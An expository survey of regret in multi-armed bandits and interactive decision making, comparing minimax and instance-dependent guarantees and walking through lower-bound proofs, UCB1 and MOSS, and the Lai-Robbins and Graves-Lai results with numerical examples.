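# Minimax regret and instance-dependent regret in sequential decisions with finite samples

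## The decision problem and two ways to judge an algorithm

In sequential decision making under uncertainty, a learner repeatedly makes decisions in an unknown environment. Each decision yields a reward and information that helps with later decisions. Performance is usually measured by *regret*, the expected reward of making the best decision in every round minus the expected reward of the decisions the learner made. The problem arises in medical treatment, online advertising and robot control. Its simplest version, the multi-armed bandit, is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) traces the bandit problem to Thompson, who was motivated by clinical trials, and to Robbins, who gave it its modern form.

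Regret depends on the environment, which the learner does not know, so a useful guarantee has to cover many environments. A *minimax* guarantee bounds regret by a single number for every environment in a class, so that number must be large enough for the worst one. An *instance-dependent* guarantee has a separate bound for each environment, which is small when the best decision is clearly better than the others and large when it is hard to identify.

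Each standard has its own measure of how hard a problem is. The Decision-Estimation Coefficient, which counts regret under a model chosen by an imaginary opponent called nature, comes close to the optimal minimax regret over a finite number of rounds. The Graves-Lai coefficient, which counts regret under one fixed model, gives the optimal instance-dependent regret, but only in the limit of very many rounds. Conversely, a measure that fits the worst case well can miss how much regret an algorithm must incur over finitely many rounds to be optimal on every environment separately. Much of the theory concerns why it matters so much which model is used to count regret.

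### The protocol

A doctor treats a long series of patients with the same illness, choosing one of $A$ treatments for each. After each choice, the doctor sees how the patient fares, but not how the same patient would have fared on another treatment. Choosing which of several headlines to show each visitor to a website is the same kind of problem, with clicks in place of recoveries.

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol that covers both cases and much harder ones. There are $T$ rounds and a set $\Pi$ of possible decisions. A *model* $M$ assigns each decision $\pi$ a probability distribution $M(\pi)$ over the reward and anything else the learner observes, such as a patient's blood values. The true model is $M^\star$. In round $t$ the learner selects a decision $\pi^t$, possibly at random. The environment then draws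 a reward $r^t$ and an observation $o^t$ from $M^\star(\pi^t)$, independently of earlier draws, and the learner sees both.

The learner does not know $M^\star$, but it knows a *model class* $\mathcal{M}$, the set of models it considers possible, and the theory assumes that $M^\star$ is in this class. The class encodes the learner's prior knowledge. In the multi-armed bandit, the decisions are $A$ separate *arms*, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. The class allows every combination of mean rewards, so playing one arm reveals nothing about the others. If the arms are instead doses of one drug, and the class contains only models in which the benefit rises linearly with the dose, a trial of one dose is informative about all of them. In the full-information problem, the opposite extreme from the bandit, the learner observes the reward of every decision, whichever one it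 chose, so it has no need to explore.

Reinforcement learning fits the same protocol if each decision is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state of a multi-step process. The reward is then the total reward from one run of the process, and the observation is the full record of states, actions and rewards in that run. The multi-armed bandit is enough for nearly all of the rest of this section.

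### Regret and gaps

Write $f^M(\pi)$ for the mean reward of decision $\pi$ under model $M$, which the theory takes to lie between 0 and 1, and $\pi_M$ for the decision with the highest mean. If $M$ is the true model, the regret of an algorithm over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_M(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi^t)\big].$$

The *gap* of a decision $\pi$ is the average reward lost by making it once instead of the best decision $\pi_M$, $\Delta(\pi)=f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)$. Regret is the sum over all decisions of the gap times the expected number of rounds in which the learner makes that decision. Suppose three treatments cure 70, 60 and 40 per cent of patients. A doctor who treats 1,000 people and gives the second treatment to 120 of them and the third to 30 has a regret of $0.1\times 120+0.3\times 30=21$, which means 21 fewer cures on average than if everyone had received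 the first treatment.

Some papers define regret using the realized rewards, noise included, instead of their means. On a given run, the two versions can differ by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. The difference does not affect the order of a worst-case regret that already grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but it would be much larger than a regret that grows like $\log T$.

A sensible learner should at least have *sublinear* regret, meaning that its regret per round tends to zero as $T$ grows. The obvious strategy of playing each arm once and then always playing the one with the better average so far can fail to achieve this. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. With probability 1/4 the better arm gives 0 on its first trial, its average stays at 0, and the learner never returns to it. The learner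 then loses 1/4 in expected reward in each later round, so its expected regret is at least about $T/16$. A learner that saw both rewards in every round would not get stuck in this way, but one that sees only the chosen arm's reward has to spend some rounds on arms that look worse.

### Which comes first, the model or the number of rounds

An algorithm, in this setting, is a rule that turns the history of decisions, rewards and observations into a probability distribution for the next decision. The minimax regret of a model class is

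$$\inf_{\mathrm{Alg}}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\ \mathrm{Reg}_M(T).$$

The formula describes a game between a learner and nature. For a given $T$, the learner picks an algorithm, and nature then picks the model in the class on which that algorithm has the most regret. Knowing this, the learner picks the algorithm whose worst-case regret is smallest. Foster and colleagues also show that, under mild technical conditions, the value of this game stays the same if nature goes first by announcing a probability distribution over models and the learner then designs an algorithm against it.

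Both players know $T$ when they choose, so the worst model can change with $T$. For the multi-armed bandit with Gaussian noise, the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, and the models that force it have gaps of order $\sqrt{A/T}$. With two arms, ignoring constants, this gap is about 0.014 for 10,000 rounds and 0.0014 for a million. A larger gap would be easy to detect, and missing a smaller one would add little regret. Each point on a plot of minimax regret against $T$ therefore corresponds to a different model, so the curve does not show how any one learner's regret grows in any one environment.

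An instance-dependent guarantee has the form

$$\text{for every } M\in\mathcal{M} \text{ and every } T:\quad \mathrm{Reg}_M(T)\le B(M,T),$$

where the bound $B$ may depend on the particular model, for example through its gaps. A typical $B$ for the multi-armed bandit is a constant times the sum of $\log T/\Delta(\pi)$ over the arms that are not best. Here one fixes the model and then lets $T$ grow: a gap of 0.1 stays at 0.1 however many patients the doctor treats. Growth like $\log T$ on every single model is thus compatible with a minimax regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

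Many results of this kind hold only in the limit. For each model, the bound is accurate after some number of rounds, but that number may depend on the model and may have no upper limit over the whole class, so the convergence is pointwise but not necessarily uniform.

Minimax and instance-dependent regret go by several names. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) uses "distribution-free" and "distribution-dependent" for roughly the same pair. Other papers use "worst-case" or "instance-independent" for minimax and "problem-dependent" for instance-dependent.

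Both standards have drawbacks. Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, call minimax regret "inherently pessimistic" and point to earlier work in which algorithms with optimal worst-case regret are arbitrarily far from optimal on easier models. Minimax regret can also be uninformative when the class is too large. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies arms whose rewards depend on hidden, changing states. No useful minimax bound is attainable for general classes of such problems, yet the paper's algorithm has instance-dependent regret of order $f(T)^2\log T$, where $f$ can be chosen to grow without limit as slowly as one likes. Instance-dependent bounds are uninformative for models with tiny gaps, where $\log T/\Delta$ exceeds any loss the learner could suffer in $T$ rounds. The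 thesis *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) also notes that a policy can be optimal on each model and still poor in the worst case, and vice versa.

### Why the best regret on one model is zero

The lowest regret that any algorithm can have on a given model is zero, so it is not a useful instance-dependent benchmark. A doctor who always prescribes treatment 1, whatever the outcomes, has no regret on any model where treatment 1 is best, and an algorithm that experiments cannot match that. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses this example to show that no positive lower bound can hold for every algorithm on every model. Without further conditions, one can prove only that every algorithm has regret of at least a certain multiple of $\log T$ on at least one model.

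Minimax regret does not have this problem, because the stubborn doctor's worst case is a model in which treatment 1 is inferior, and there the regret grows in proportion to $T$. An instance-dependent theory has to exclude such doctors explicitly, by comparing only *consistent* algorithms, those whose regret grows more slowly than a stated rate on every model in the class. This requirement brings back a worst-case element, as a condition on the algorithm instead of as part of the bound.

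The required rate differs from paper to paper. Wagenmaker and Foster require sublinear regret, $o(T)$, on every model. *Bandit algorithms* (2020) uses a stricter condition common in the bandit literature, regret $o(T^a)$ for every $a>0$. An algorithm satisfies this condition if its regret is at most a power of $\log T$ on all models, but violates it if its regret is of order $T^{0.1}$ on even one model. *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts* (2026) adapts the condition to a problem with shifting rewards.

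An algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on some models still satisfies the $o(T)$ condition, and by allowing more regret on those models, it can explore about half as much as usual on others. Lower bounds with an exact constant in front of $\log T$ therefore need the stricter condition.

Both versions concern only the limit. *Online Learning with Gaussian Payoffs and Side Observations* (2015) points out that the asymptotic notion does not apply to finite-horizon problems, because an algorithm may do anything in its first 10,000 rounds and still be consistent. One alternative is to require a worst-case rate. *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit* (2026) does this for decisions that form a continuum of dimension $d$, along which the mean reward changes gradually. Its lower bound covers only algorithms that reach the standard worst-case rate for that problem, $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$,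 on every instance.

Requiring consistency makes the ideal meaningful. An algorithm is *instance-optimal* if its regret on every model matches the lowest that any consistent algorithm can have there. Even an algorithm designed for one particular model cannot do better on that model unless it gives up consistency and accepts large regret on some other model. When $T$ is very large, this lowest regret is approximately the Graves-Lai coefficient times $\log T$.

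### How far apart two models are

Whether a learner can afford to stop experimenting depends on how easily its data tell the true model from others in the class. A *divergence* puts a number on this for two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, with densities $p$ and $q$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over data drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how much more likely the data are under $P$ than under $Q$:

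$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p\,\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

The squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the two densities point by point and adds up the squared differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(P,Q)=\int\big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\,\big)^2.$$

KL divergence depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$ and can be infinite. Squared Hellinger distance is symmetric, never exceeds 2, and is never larger than the KL divergence.

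For two Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and means that differ by $\Delta$, the KL divergence is $\Delta^2/2$ and the squared Hellinger distance is $2-2\exp(-\Delta^2/8)$, which is close to $\Delta^2/4$ when $\Delta$ is small. For $\Delta=0.1$, these are 0.005 and just under 0.0025. KL divergence adds up over independent draws, so $n$ plays of the same arm give a total of $n\Delta^2/2$, and a learner can reliably tell the two means apart only once this total is of order 1. That takes a few hundred plays for $\Delta=0.1$ and a hundred times as many for $\Delta=0.01$. This is also why the gaps in the hardest bandit models are so small. With two arms whose means differ by $1/\sqrt{T}$, even $T$ plays of one arm give a total of only 1/2.

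In the Gaussian case, the means determine how easily two arms can be told apart, but in general they do not. Foster and Rakhlin describe a bandit in which every arm but one has Gaussian rewards with mean 1/2, while the remaining, best arm gives reward 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Although the means differ by only 1/4, a single play of the best arm identifies it, since a Gaussian reward is practically never exactly 0 or 1. The squared Hellinger distance between the two reward distributions is 2, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. The asymptotic theory of instance-dependent regret uses KL divergence, while the Decision-Estimation Coefficient uses squared Hellinger distance, which stays finite in cases like this one.

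In either theory, one of the two models being compared is often a *nominal model*, a fixed reference point that Foster and colleagues describe as a "guess for the true model". The divergence between the nominal model and each rival, at the decisions the learner makes, determines how quickly the learner's data confirm the guess or rule it out.

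## Worst-case regret in the multi-armed bandit

To prove that the minimax regret of a bandit with $A$ arms is at least of order $\sqrt{AT}$, we must find, for every algorithm, a model on which its regret is at least of that order. The proof uses a family of models so similar that the learner cannot tell which one it faces.

### The lower bound

Let all rewards be Gaussian with variance 1. In the base model $M_0$, every arm has mean $1/2$. There are also $A$ altered copies: in $M_j$, arm $j$ has mean $1/2+\Delta$ and the other arms stay at $1/2$. All arms are equally good in $M_0$, so nobody has regret there, and the base model serves only as a reference for counting pulls. On $M_j$, each round spent on an arm other than $j$ costs $\Delta$. If $N_j$ is the number of times the learner plays arm $j$, the regret is

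$$\mathrm{Reg}_{M_j}(T)=\Delta\,\big(T-\mathbb{E}_j[N_j]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_j$ is the expectation under $M_j$.

For any algorithm run on $M_0$, the expected numbers of pulls of the $A$ arms sum to $T$, so some arm $j$ is pulled at most $T/A$ times in expectation. We then switch the model to $M_j$.

The learner can notice the switch only by playing arm $j$, since the models agree everywhere else. Each pull of arm $j$ contributes a KL divergence of $\Delta^2/2$. The divergence between the two distributions of the whole history is therefore

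$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_j)=\mathbb{E}_0[N_j]\,\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\le\frac{T\Delta^2}{2A}.$$

The equality holds even though the algorithm adapts to its data, because given the same history, the algorithm chooses its next arm with the same probabilities under both models. The choice therefore adds no information about which model is true.

Now set $\Delta=c\sqrt{A/T}$ for a constant $c\le 1/2$, with $T\ge A$. The divergence is then at most $c^2/2$, however large $T$ is. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a statement about probabilities: no event can differ in probability between the two models by more than the square root of half the divergence, which is at most $c/2$. Since $N_j$ lies between 0 and $T$, its expectation can differ by at most $T$ times that amount:

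$$\mathbb{E}_j[N_j]\le\frac{T}{A}+\frac{cT}{2}\le\frac{3T}{4}$$

for two or more arms. So on $M_j$ the learner spends at least a quarter of its rounds on inferior arms, and its regret is at least $\Delta T/4=(c/4)\sqrt{AT}$.

The proof must fix the algorithm before choosing which arm to make best. If it compared $M_0$ only with $M_3$, an algorithm that always plays arm 3 would have zero regret on both. Foster and Rakhlin prove the bound from a slightly different base model, in which arm 1 is already ahead by $\Delta$ and each alternative raises one other arm by $2\Delta$. An algorithm that plays arm 1 less than half the time then has large regret on the base model, and one that plays it more often leaves some other arm almost untested. They point out that here, too, the number of arms enters the bound only because the alternative depends on the algorithm.

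With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the hard gap is $\sqrt{10/10{,}000}\approx 0.03$ and $\sqrt{AT}$ is about 316. The neglected arm gets at most 1,000 pulls, which at a gap of 0.03 yield a total divergence of about 0.5, too little to identify the arm reliably. Over a million rounds, an equal share is 100,000 pulls, and the same gap yields a divergence of about 50, so the model with that gap is no longer hard. The hard gap for a million rounds is about 0.003. In general, a model with gap $\Delta$ is among the hardest only while $T$ is of order $A/\Delta^2$.

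### Regret at a fixed horizon as the gap varies

Fixing $T$ and varying the gap shows the same thing from the other side. For one special case with two arms, Kobzar and Kohn (2022), in *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit*, compute the whole curve. Each reward is 0 or 1, the arms succeed with probabilities $(1+\Delta)/2$ and $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the learner knows that the two probabilities add up to 1 but not which arm is better. A success on one arm is then as informative as a failure on the other. The learner has no need to explore, and Kobzar and Kohn prove that the minimax optimal strategy is to play whichever arm looks better so far. With $\gamma=\Delta\sqrt{T}$, the regret of this strategy is approximately

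$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2}\left[\gamma+\Big(\frac1\gamma-\gamma\Big)\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2}\Big)-\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,e^{-\gamma^2/2}\right],$$

where erf is the error function, $\operatorname{erf}(x)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^x e^{-s^2}ds$. The error in this approximation stays bounded as $T$ grows and the gap shrinks. For 10,000 rounds the formula gives:

| Gap between the arms | Approximate regret |
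|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.7 |
| 0.0127 | 26.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 |

With $T=10{,}000$ rounds and a gap of $\Delta=0.001$, the learner does hardly better than by tossing a coin, which would give a regret of $\Delta T/2=5$. The regret is small because each mistake adds only 0.001. At a gap of 0.1, each mistake adds a hundred times as much, but the learner makes so few that the total is about the same. The regret peaks at about $0.265\sqrt{T}$, when the gap is about $1.27/\sqrt{T}$, and at larger gaps it falls like $1/(2\Delta)$.

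In the ordinary two-armed bandit, the learner does not know that the probabilities add up to 1, so it has to spend rounds on the arm that looks worse. This raises the regret curve without changing its shape. Wager and Xu (2021), in *Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments*, write the gap as $\delta/\sqrt{T}$ and use earlier bounds to show that the smallest worst-case regret at that gap, divided by $\sqrt{T}$, falls like $\log(\delta)/\delta$ as $\delta$ grows. The exact height of the peak is unknown. Rewards of $-1$ and $1$ double all the figures above, so Kobzar and Kohn's peak becomes $0.530\sqrt{T}$. For two general arms with these rewards, earlier results put the minimax regret between $0.612\sqrt{T}$ and $0.752\sqrt{T}$ when $T$ is large.

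Some algorithms do not benefit from a larger gap. Wager and Xu study algorithms for which a small change in the data, measured on the scale of $\sqrt{T}$, changes the probability of playing each arm only a little. One example is Thompson sampling with a prior that is informative on that scale, which plays each arm with the probability that it is best given the prior and the data so far. The regret of such an algorithm divided by $\sqrt{T}$ stays above a positive constant however large $\delta$ becomes, because the algorithm abandons a bad arm too slowly early on.

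### Matching the lower bound

An algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ on every model must handle all of these gaps without being given the true one. The usual starting point is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) method, which adds to each arm's average reward a bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more, then plays the arm with the highest sum. The method can therefore choose an arm either because its average is high or because it has been pulled only a few times.

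Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed the standard version, UCB1. After $s$ pulls of an arm, its bonus in round $t$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s}}.$$

UCB1 pulls the arm with the largest sum of average observed reward and a bonus $\sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$, where $t$ is the current round and $n$ is the number of times that arm has been pulled. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that this sum falls below the arm's true mean is at most $t^{-4}$ for any given $n$. These failures are rare enough that their total contribution to the regret stays bounded over any number of rounds.

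This caution adds regret in the worst case. Under UCB1, an inferior arm with gap $\Delta$ adds at most about $\log T/\Delta$ to the regret, and never more than $\Delta$ times the number of pulls it receives. Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, balance these two limits and find that the guarantee is weakest when every inferior arm has gap $\sqrt{10A\log T/T}$, where the regret bound is $\sqrt{10(A-1)T\log T}$. That exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, again without constants, the hardest gap for UCB1 is about 0.1, compared with 0.03 for the lower bound, and its regret bound is about 960, compared with 316.

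*A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) shows that the regret of a UCB algorithm on two arms can reach order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ only when the gap between the arms' mean rewards is of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.

Audibert and Bubeck remove the extra factor in 2009 by changing the bonus. Their algorithm is called MOSS, for Minimax Optimal Strategy in the Stochastic case, and its bonus after $s$ pulls is

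$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{\log(T/(As)),\,0\}}{s}}.$$

UCB1's bonus depends on the current round, so an arm's bonus creeps up again while the learner neglects it. The MOSS bonus depends on how the arm's pulls compare with an equal share of the rounds, $T/A$. Once an arm has had its share, the bonus is zero and the arm competes on its average alone. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the two bonuses in the last round are:

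| Pulls of the arm so far | UCB1 bonus | MOSS bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0 |

The lower bound shows why it is sensible to stop after $T/A$ pulls of an arm. By then, the error in the arm's average is typically of order $\sqrt{A/T}$, the same as the gap used in the lower bound. Choosing an arm that is worse by this much in every round gives regret of only $\sqrt{A/T}\times T=\sqrt{AT}$, and the learner cannot avoid regret of this order in the worst case.

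Audibert and Bubeck prove that the regret of MOSS is at most $49\sqrt{AT}$ for all reward distributions on $[0,1]$, and state that careful tuning reduces the constant to 5.7. The lower bound they quote from earlier work is $\sqrt{AT}/20$. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) later gave a short proof that MOSS has regret at most $(A-1)+17\sqrt{AT}$. The upper and lower bounds both scale as $\sqrt{AT}$, but their constants are far apart. In the example with 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is about 16. The upper bound with constant 49 is over 15,000, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 10,000, and the one with constant 17 is about 5,400.

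*On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) traces the idea behind MOSS to work by Lai in 1987. MOSS requires $T$ in advance. Its bound for fixed gaps also has an extra factor of $A$, and Audibert and Bubeck expect UCB1 to outperform it on any fixed model as $T$ grows.

### A smaller class has a smaller minimax regret

The value $\sqrt{AT}$ describes the class of all bandits with $A$ arms. If the learner can rule out part of this class beforehand, the minimax regret may fall, although the model it faces is the same as before. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, work this out for learners who know that exactly $m$ of the $A$ arms are tied for best. (They write $K$ for the number of arms and $A$ for the number of best ones.) Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is

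$$\frac{A-m}{\sqrt{Am}}\,\sqrt{T}.$$

For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 285 with one best arm, 71 with five and 11 with nine. A model with five best arms belongs both to the class of all ten-armed bandits, where the value is about 316, and to the class with $m=5$, where it is about 71. Which figure applies depends on what the learner knew at the start.

The algorithm that attains this rate picks a random subset of the arms and runs MOSS on it. With 1,000 arms, 100 of them best, and a million rounds, a subset of 138 arms is enough to make the chance of missing every best arm at most one in two million. If nearly all arms are best, a few are enough, and the subset usually contains no inferior arm, so the regret is zero. Suppose 999 of 1,000 arms are best and the learner samples two. The sample includes the bad arm with probability 1/500, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ only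 in that case. The expected regret is small because most runs have no regret, but a few have a lot. Ji and colleagues show that such runs are unavoidable, because any algorithm that attains the improved expected rate has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, with a probability that does not vanish.

For small $m$, the lower bound follows the earlier proof, with groups of $m$ arms in place of single arms. This argument fails once more than half the arms are best, because any two models then share a best arm, which the learner can play without telling the models apart. Ji and colleagues return to the model with all arms equal. Instead of raising the mean reward of the arm that the algorithm neglects, they lower the means of the $A-m$ arms that it plays most by about $1/\sqrt{T}$. In the all-equal model, those arms receive at least a fraction $(A-m)/A$ of the rounds. The learner cannot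 detect so small a change, so it keeps playing them about as often and loses about $\sqrt{T}\,(A-m)/A$. Pinsker's inequality is too crude for this step because it allows an error of a constant fraction of $T$, which can be far more than the number of pulls of those arms. The proof uses a sharper comparison that preserves the expected number of pulls up to a constant factor and a negligible remainder.

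All this requires the learner to know $m$ at least roughly. Ji and colleagues prove that if an algorithm has nearly minimax regret for $m$ best arms, then on some model with a much smaller number $m'$ its regret exceeds the minimax value for $m'$ by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/m'}$, up to logarithms. With 1,000 arms again, and ignoring constants and logarithms, an algorithm tuned to 100 best arms has regret of about $2.8\sqrt{T}$ when there are 100. On some model with a single best arm, its regret is about $316\sqrt{T}$, ten times the $32\sqrt{T}$ that an algorithm designed for that case can guarantee. This happens because low regret with many best arms leaves few rounds for arms that look inferior, so some group of $m'$ arms goes almost untested. If those arms are in fact the best, the algorithm samples them too rarely to detect it in time.

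Zhu and Nowak (2020), in *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms*, showed that no algorithm can be minimax optimal for every number $m$ of best arms at once. They also showed that a learner that knows the best arm's mean reward, but not how many arms attain it, can come within logarithmic factors of the minimax regret for every $m$.

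## Instance-dependent regret and the Graves-Lai program

When the model stays fixed as $T$ grows, the learner's evidence can accumulate without limit, unlike in the minimax lower bound. The learner can eventually identify the best arm, and its regret depends on how certain it has to be. Settling on the wrong arm causes regret proportional to $T$, so the probability of that mistake has to fall to roughly $1/T$. This requires evidence of about $\log T$ (natural log) in KL divergence. Lai and Robbins turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1985.

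### The Lai-Robbins bound

Let $M$ be the true model of a multi-armed bandit and $j$ a suboptimal arm with gap $\Delta_j$. Let $M'$ be another model in the class that differs from $M$ only in arm $j$, which has the highest mean under $M'$. A consistent algorithm must also have low regret under $M'$, so it must play arm $j$ almost all the time there. The true model is unknown, so under $M$ the algorithm must play arm $j$ often enough to distinguish $M$ from $M'$.

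Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove this in a few lines. They start, as in the minimax proof, by decomposing the divergence between the two distributions of the whole history. Only plays of arm $j$ contribute:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M\,\|\,P_{M'})=\mathbb{E}_M[N_j]\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(j)\,\|\,M'(j)).$$

Next comes the change of measure, which links the algorithm's behaviour on $M$ to its behaviour on $M'$. Reduce the history to a single number, the fraction $N_j/T$ of rounds spent on arm $j$. Discarding data can only lower a divergence. Write $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Then

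$$\mathbb{E}_M[N_j]\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(j)\,\|\,M'(j))\;\ge\;\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_M[N_j]}{T},\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M'}[N_j]}{T}\right).$$

The elementary inequality $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)\ge(1-p)\log\frac{1}{1-q}-\log 2$ bounds the right-hand side from below by

$$\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_M[N_j]}{T}\right)\log\frac{T}{T-\mathbb{E}_{M'}[N_j]}-\log 2.$$

Consistency now applies on both models. On $M$, arm $j$ is inferior, so $\mathbb{E}_M[N_j]/T$ tends to zero and the factor in front of the logarithm tends to 1. On $M'$, every arm except $j$ is inferior, and a consistent algorithm plays those arms $o(T^a)$ times for every $a>0$. The denominator $T-\mathbb{E}_{M'}[N_j]$ counts exactly those plays, so the logarithm is at least $(1-a)\log T$ once $T$ is large. Dividing by $\log T$, letting $T$ grow and then letting $a$ shrink to zero gives

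$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}_M[N_j]}{\log T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(j)\,\|\,M'(j))}.$$

The bound holds for every such $M'$, so it is strongest for the one whose arm $j$ is hardest to tell from the original. An algorithm that guarantees only $\sqrt{T}$ regret can explore half as much, because its $a$ cannot go below $1/2$ and the logarithm in the proof is then only about $\frac12\log T$.

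For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, $M'$ has to raise the mean of arm $j$ by slightly more than $\Delta_j$, and the divergence can be arbitrarily close to $\Delta_j^2/2$. Each suboptimal arm therefore needs about $2\log T/\Delta_j^2$ plays, each of which loses $\Delta_j$, so the arm adds $\frac{2}{\Delta_j}\log T$ to the regret. Halving the gap quadruples the plays and doubles the regret. The bound is tight, since Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) point out in *The End of Optimism?* that an existing version of UCB has exactly this regret, summed over the suboptimal arms, in the limit.

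Rewards of 0 or 1 work the same way with a different divergence. In the example of three treatments that cure 70, 60 and 40 per cent of patients, the KL divergences from the two inferior treatments to a 70 per cent cure rate are 0.0226 and 0.192. The bound requires about $44\log T$ trials of the 60 per cent treatment and $5.2\log T$ of the 40 per cent one. Over a million patients, that is roughly 610 and 72 trials, or 83 lost cures.

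The raised arm must have a distribution that the class allows. If the best treatment cures everyone, no treatment can have a higher mean, so no such $M'$ exists and the lower bound vanishes. An algorithm that uses the wrong divergence can explore too much. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) tests this on the star ratings of the ten most-rated films in the MovieLens data, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB that uses KL divergence, and Thompson sampling both treat a rating like a coin flip with the same mean. A rating varies less than such a coin flip, so it carries more information than the coin-flip model implies. The limiting regret of both algorithms on these films is 3.1 times the lowest possible.

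### The program

The Lai-Robbins argument can treat each losing arm separately because an unstructured class allows one arm to change while the others stay the same. This is often impossible in a structured class, such as the one for doses of a drug. Graves and Lai covered such cases in 1997 for controlled Markov chains, and Wagenmaker and Foster restate their result for the general protocol of models and decisions.

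Take a nominal model $M$ with a single best decision $\pi_M$. Its *alternatives* are the models in the class under which $\pi_M$ is not a best decision:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\mathrm{alt}}(M)=\{M'\in\mathcal{M}:\ \pi_M \text{ is not optimal under } M'\}.$$

An *allocation* $\eta$ assigns a number $\eta_\pi\ge 0$ to each decision, with the meaning that the learner makes decision $\pi$ about $\eta_\pi\log T$ times. The Graves-Lai coefficient is the value of the following program:

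$$\mathsf{glc}(\mathcal{M},M)=\inf_{\eta\ge 0}\ \sum_{\pi}\eta_\pi\,\Delta^M(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\pi \eta_\pi\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(\pi)\,\|\,M'(\pi))\ \ge 1\ \text{ for all } M'\in\mathcal{M}^{\mathrm{alt}}(M).$$

The objective is the regret of the allocation when $M$ is true, in units of $\log T$. The constraint requires the allocation to gather at least $\log T$ units of evidence against every alternative, the same amount that the Lai-Robbins proof requires against $M'$.

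Making the best decision $\pi_M$ adds no regret, so $\eta_{\pi_M}$ can be arbitrarily large. Choosing $\pi_M$ often enough rules out every alternative under which it would produce data with a different distribution. The learner therefore needs to explore only to rule out alternatives that agree with $M$ at $\pi_M$ but have a different best decision. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, call these alternatives "confusing" and prove that restricting the program to them does not change its value.

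For unstructured Gaussian arms, a confusing model has to raise at least one losing arm $j$ by more than its gap. The hardest such model to detect raises only arm $j$, and by barely more than $\Delta_j$. The constraint then involves only $\eta_j$, $\eta_j\Delta_j^2/2\ge1$, so $\eta_j=2/\Delta_j^2$ and the coefficient is $\sum_j 2/\Delta_j$, as before. Balsubramani describes a similar split in reinforcement learning, for one long run in which every fixed policy keeps returning to every state. If the class lets the distribution at each state-action pair vary independently, the program separates into one term for each inferior pair.

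With finitely many decisions, every consistent algorithm has regret at least $\mathsf{glc}(\mathcal{M},M)\log T-o(\log T)$ on every model $M$, where $\mathsf{glc}(\mathcal{M},M)$ is the Graves-Lai coefficient, and some algorithm has regret at most $\mathsf{glc}(\mathcal{M},M)\log T+o(\log T)$ on every model with a unique best decision. The $o(\log T)$ terms can be very large at realistic $T$, in part because the learner has to find out which allocation is optimal.

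### Nature in the program

An allocation satisfies the constraint for all alternatives if it satisfies the constraint for the alternative it provides the least evidence against. The program is therefore a game in which the learner proposes an allocation and nature, having seen it, picks the alternative that the allocation is worst at ruling out.

Nature's choice of alternative affects only the constraint, and the objective always measures regret under the nominal model $M$. The learner's regret under the alternative does not appear in the program, although avoiding that regret is the reason for exploring.

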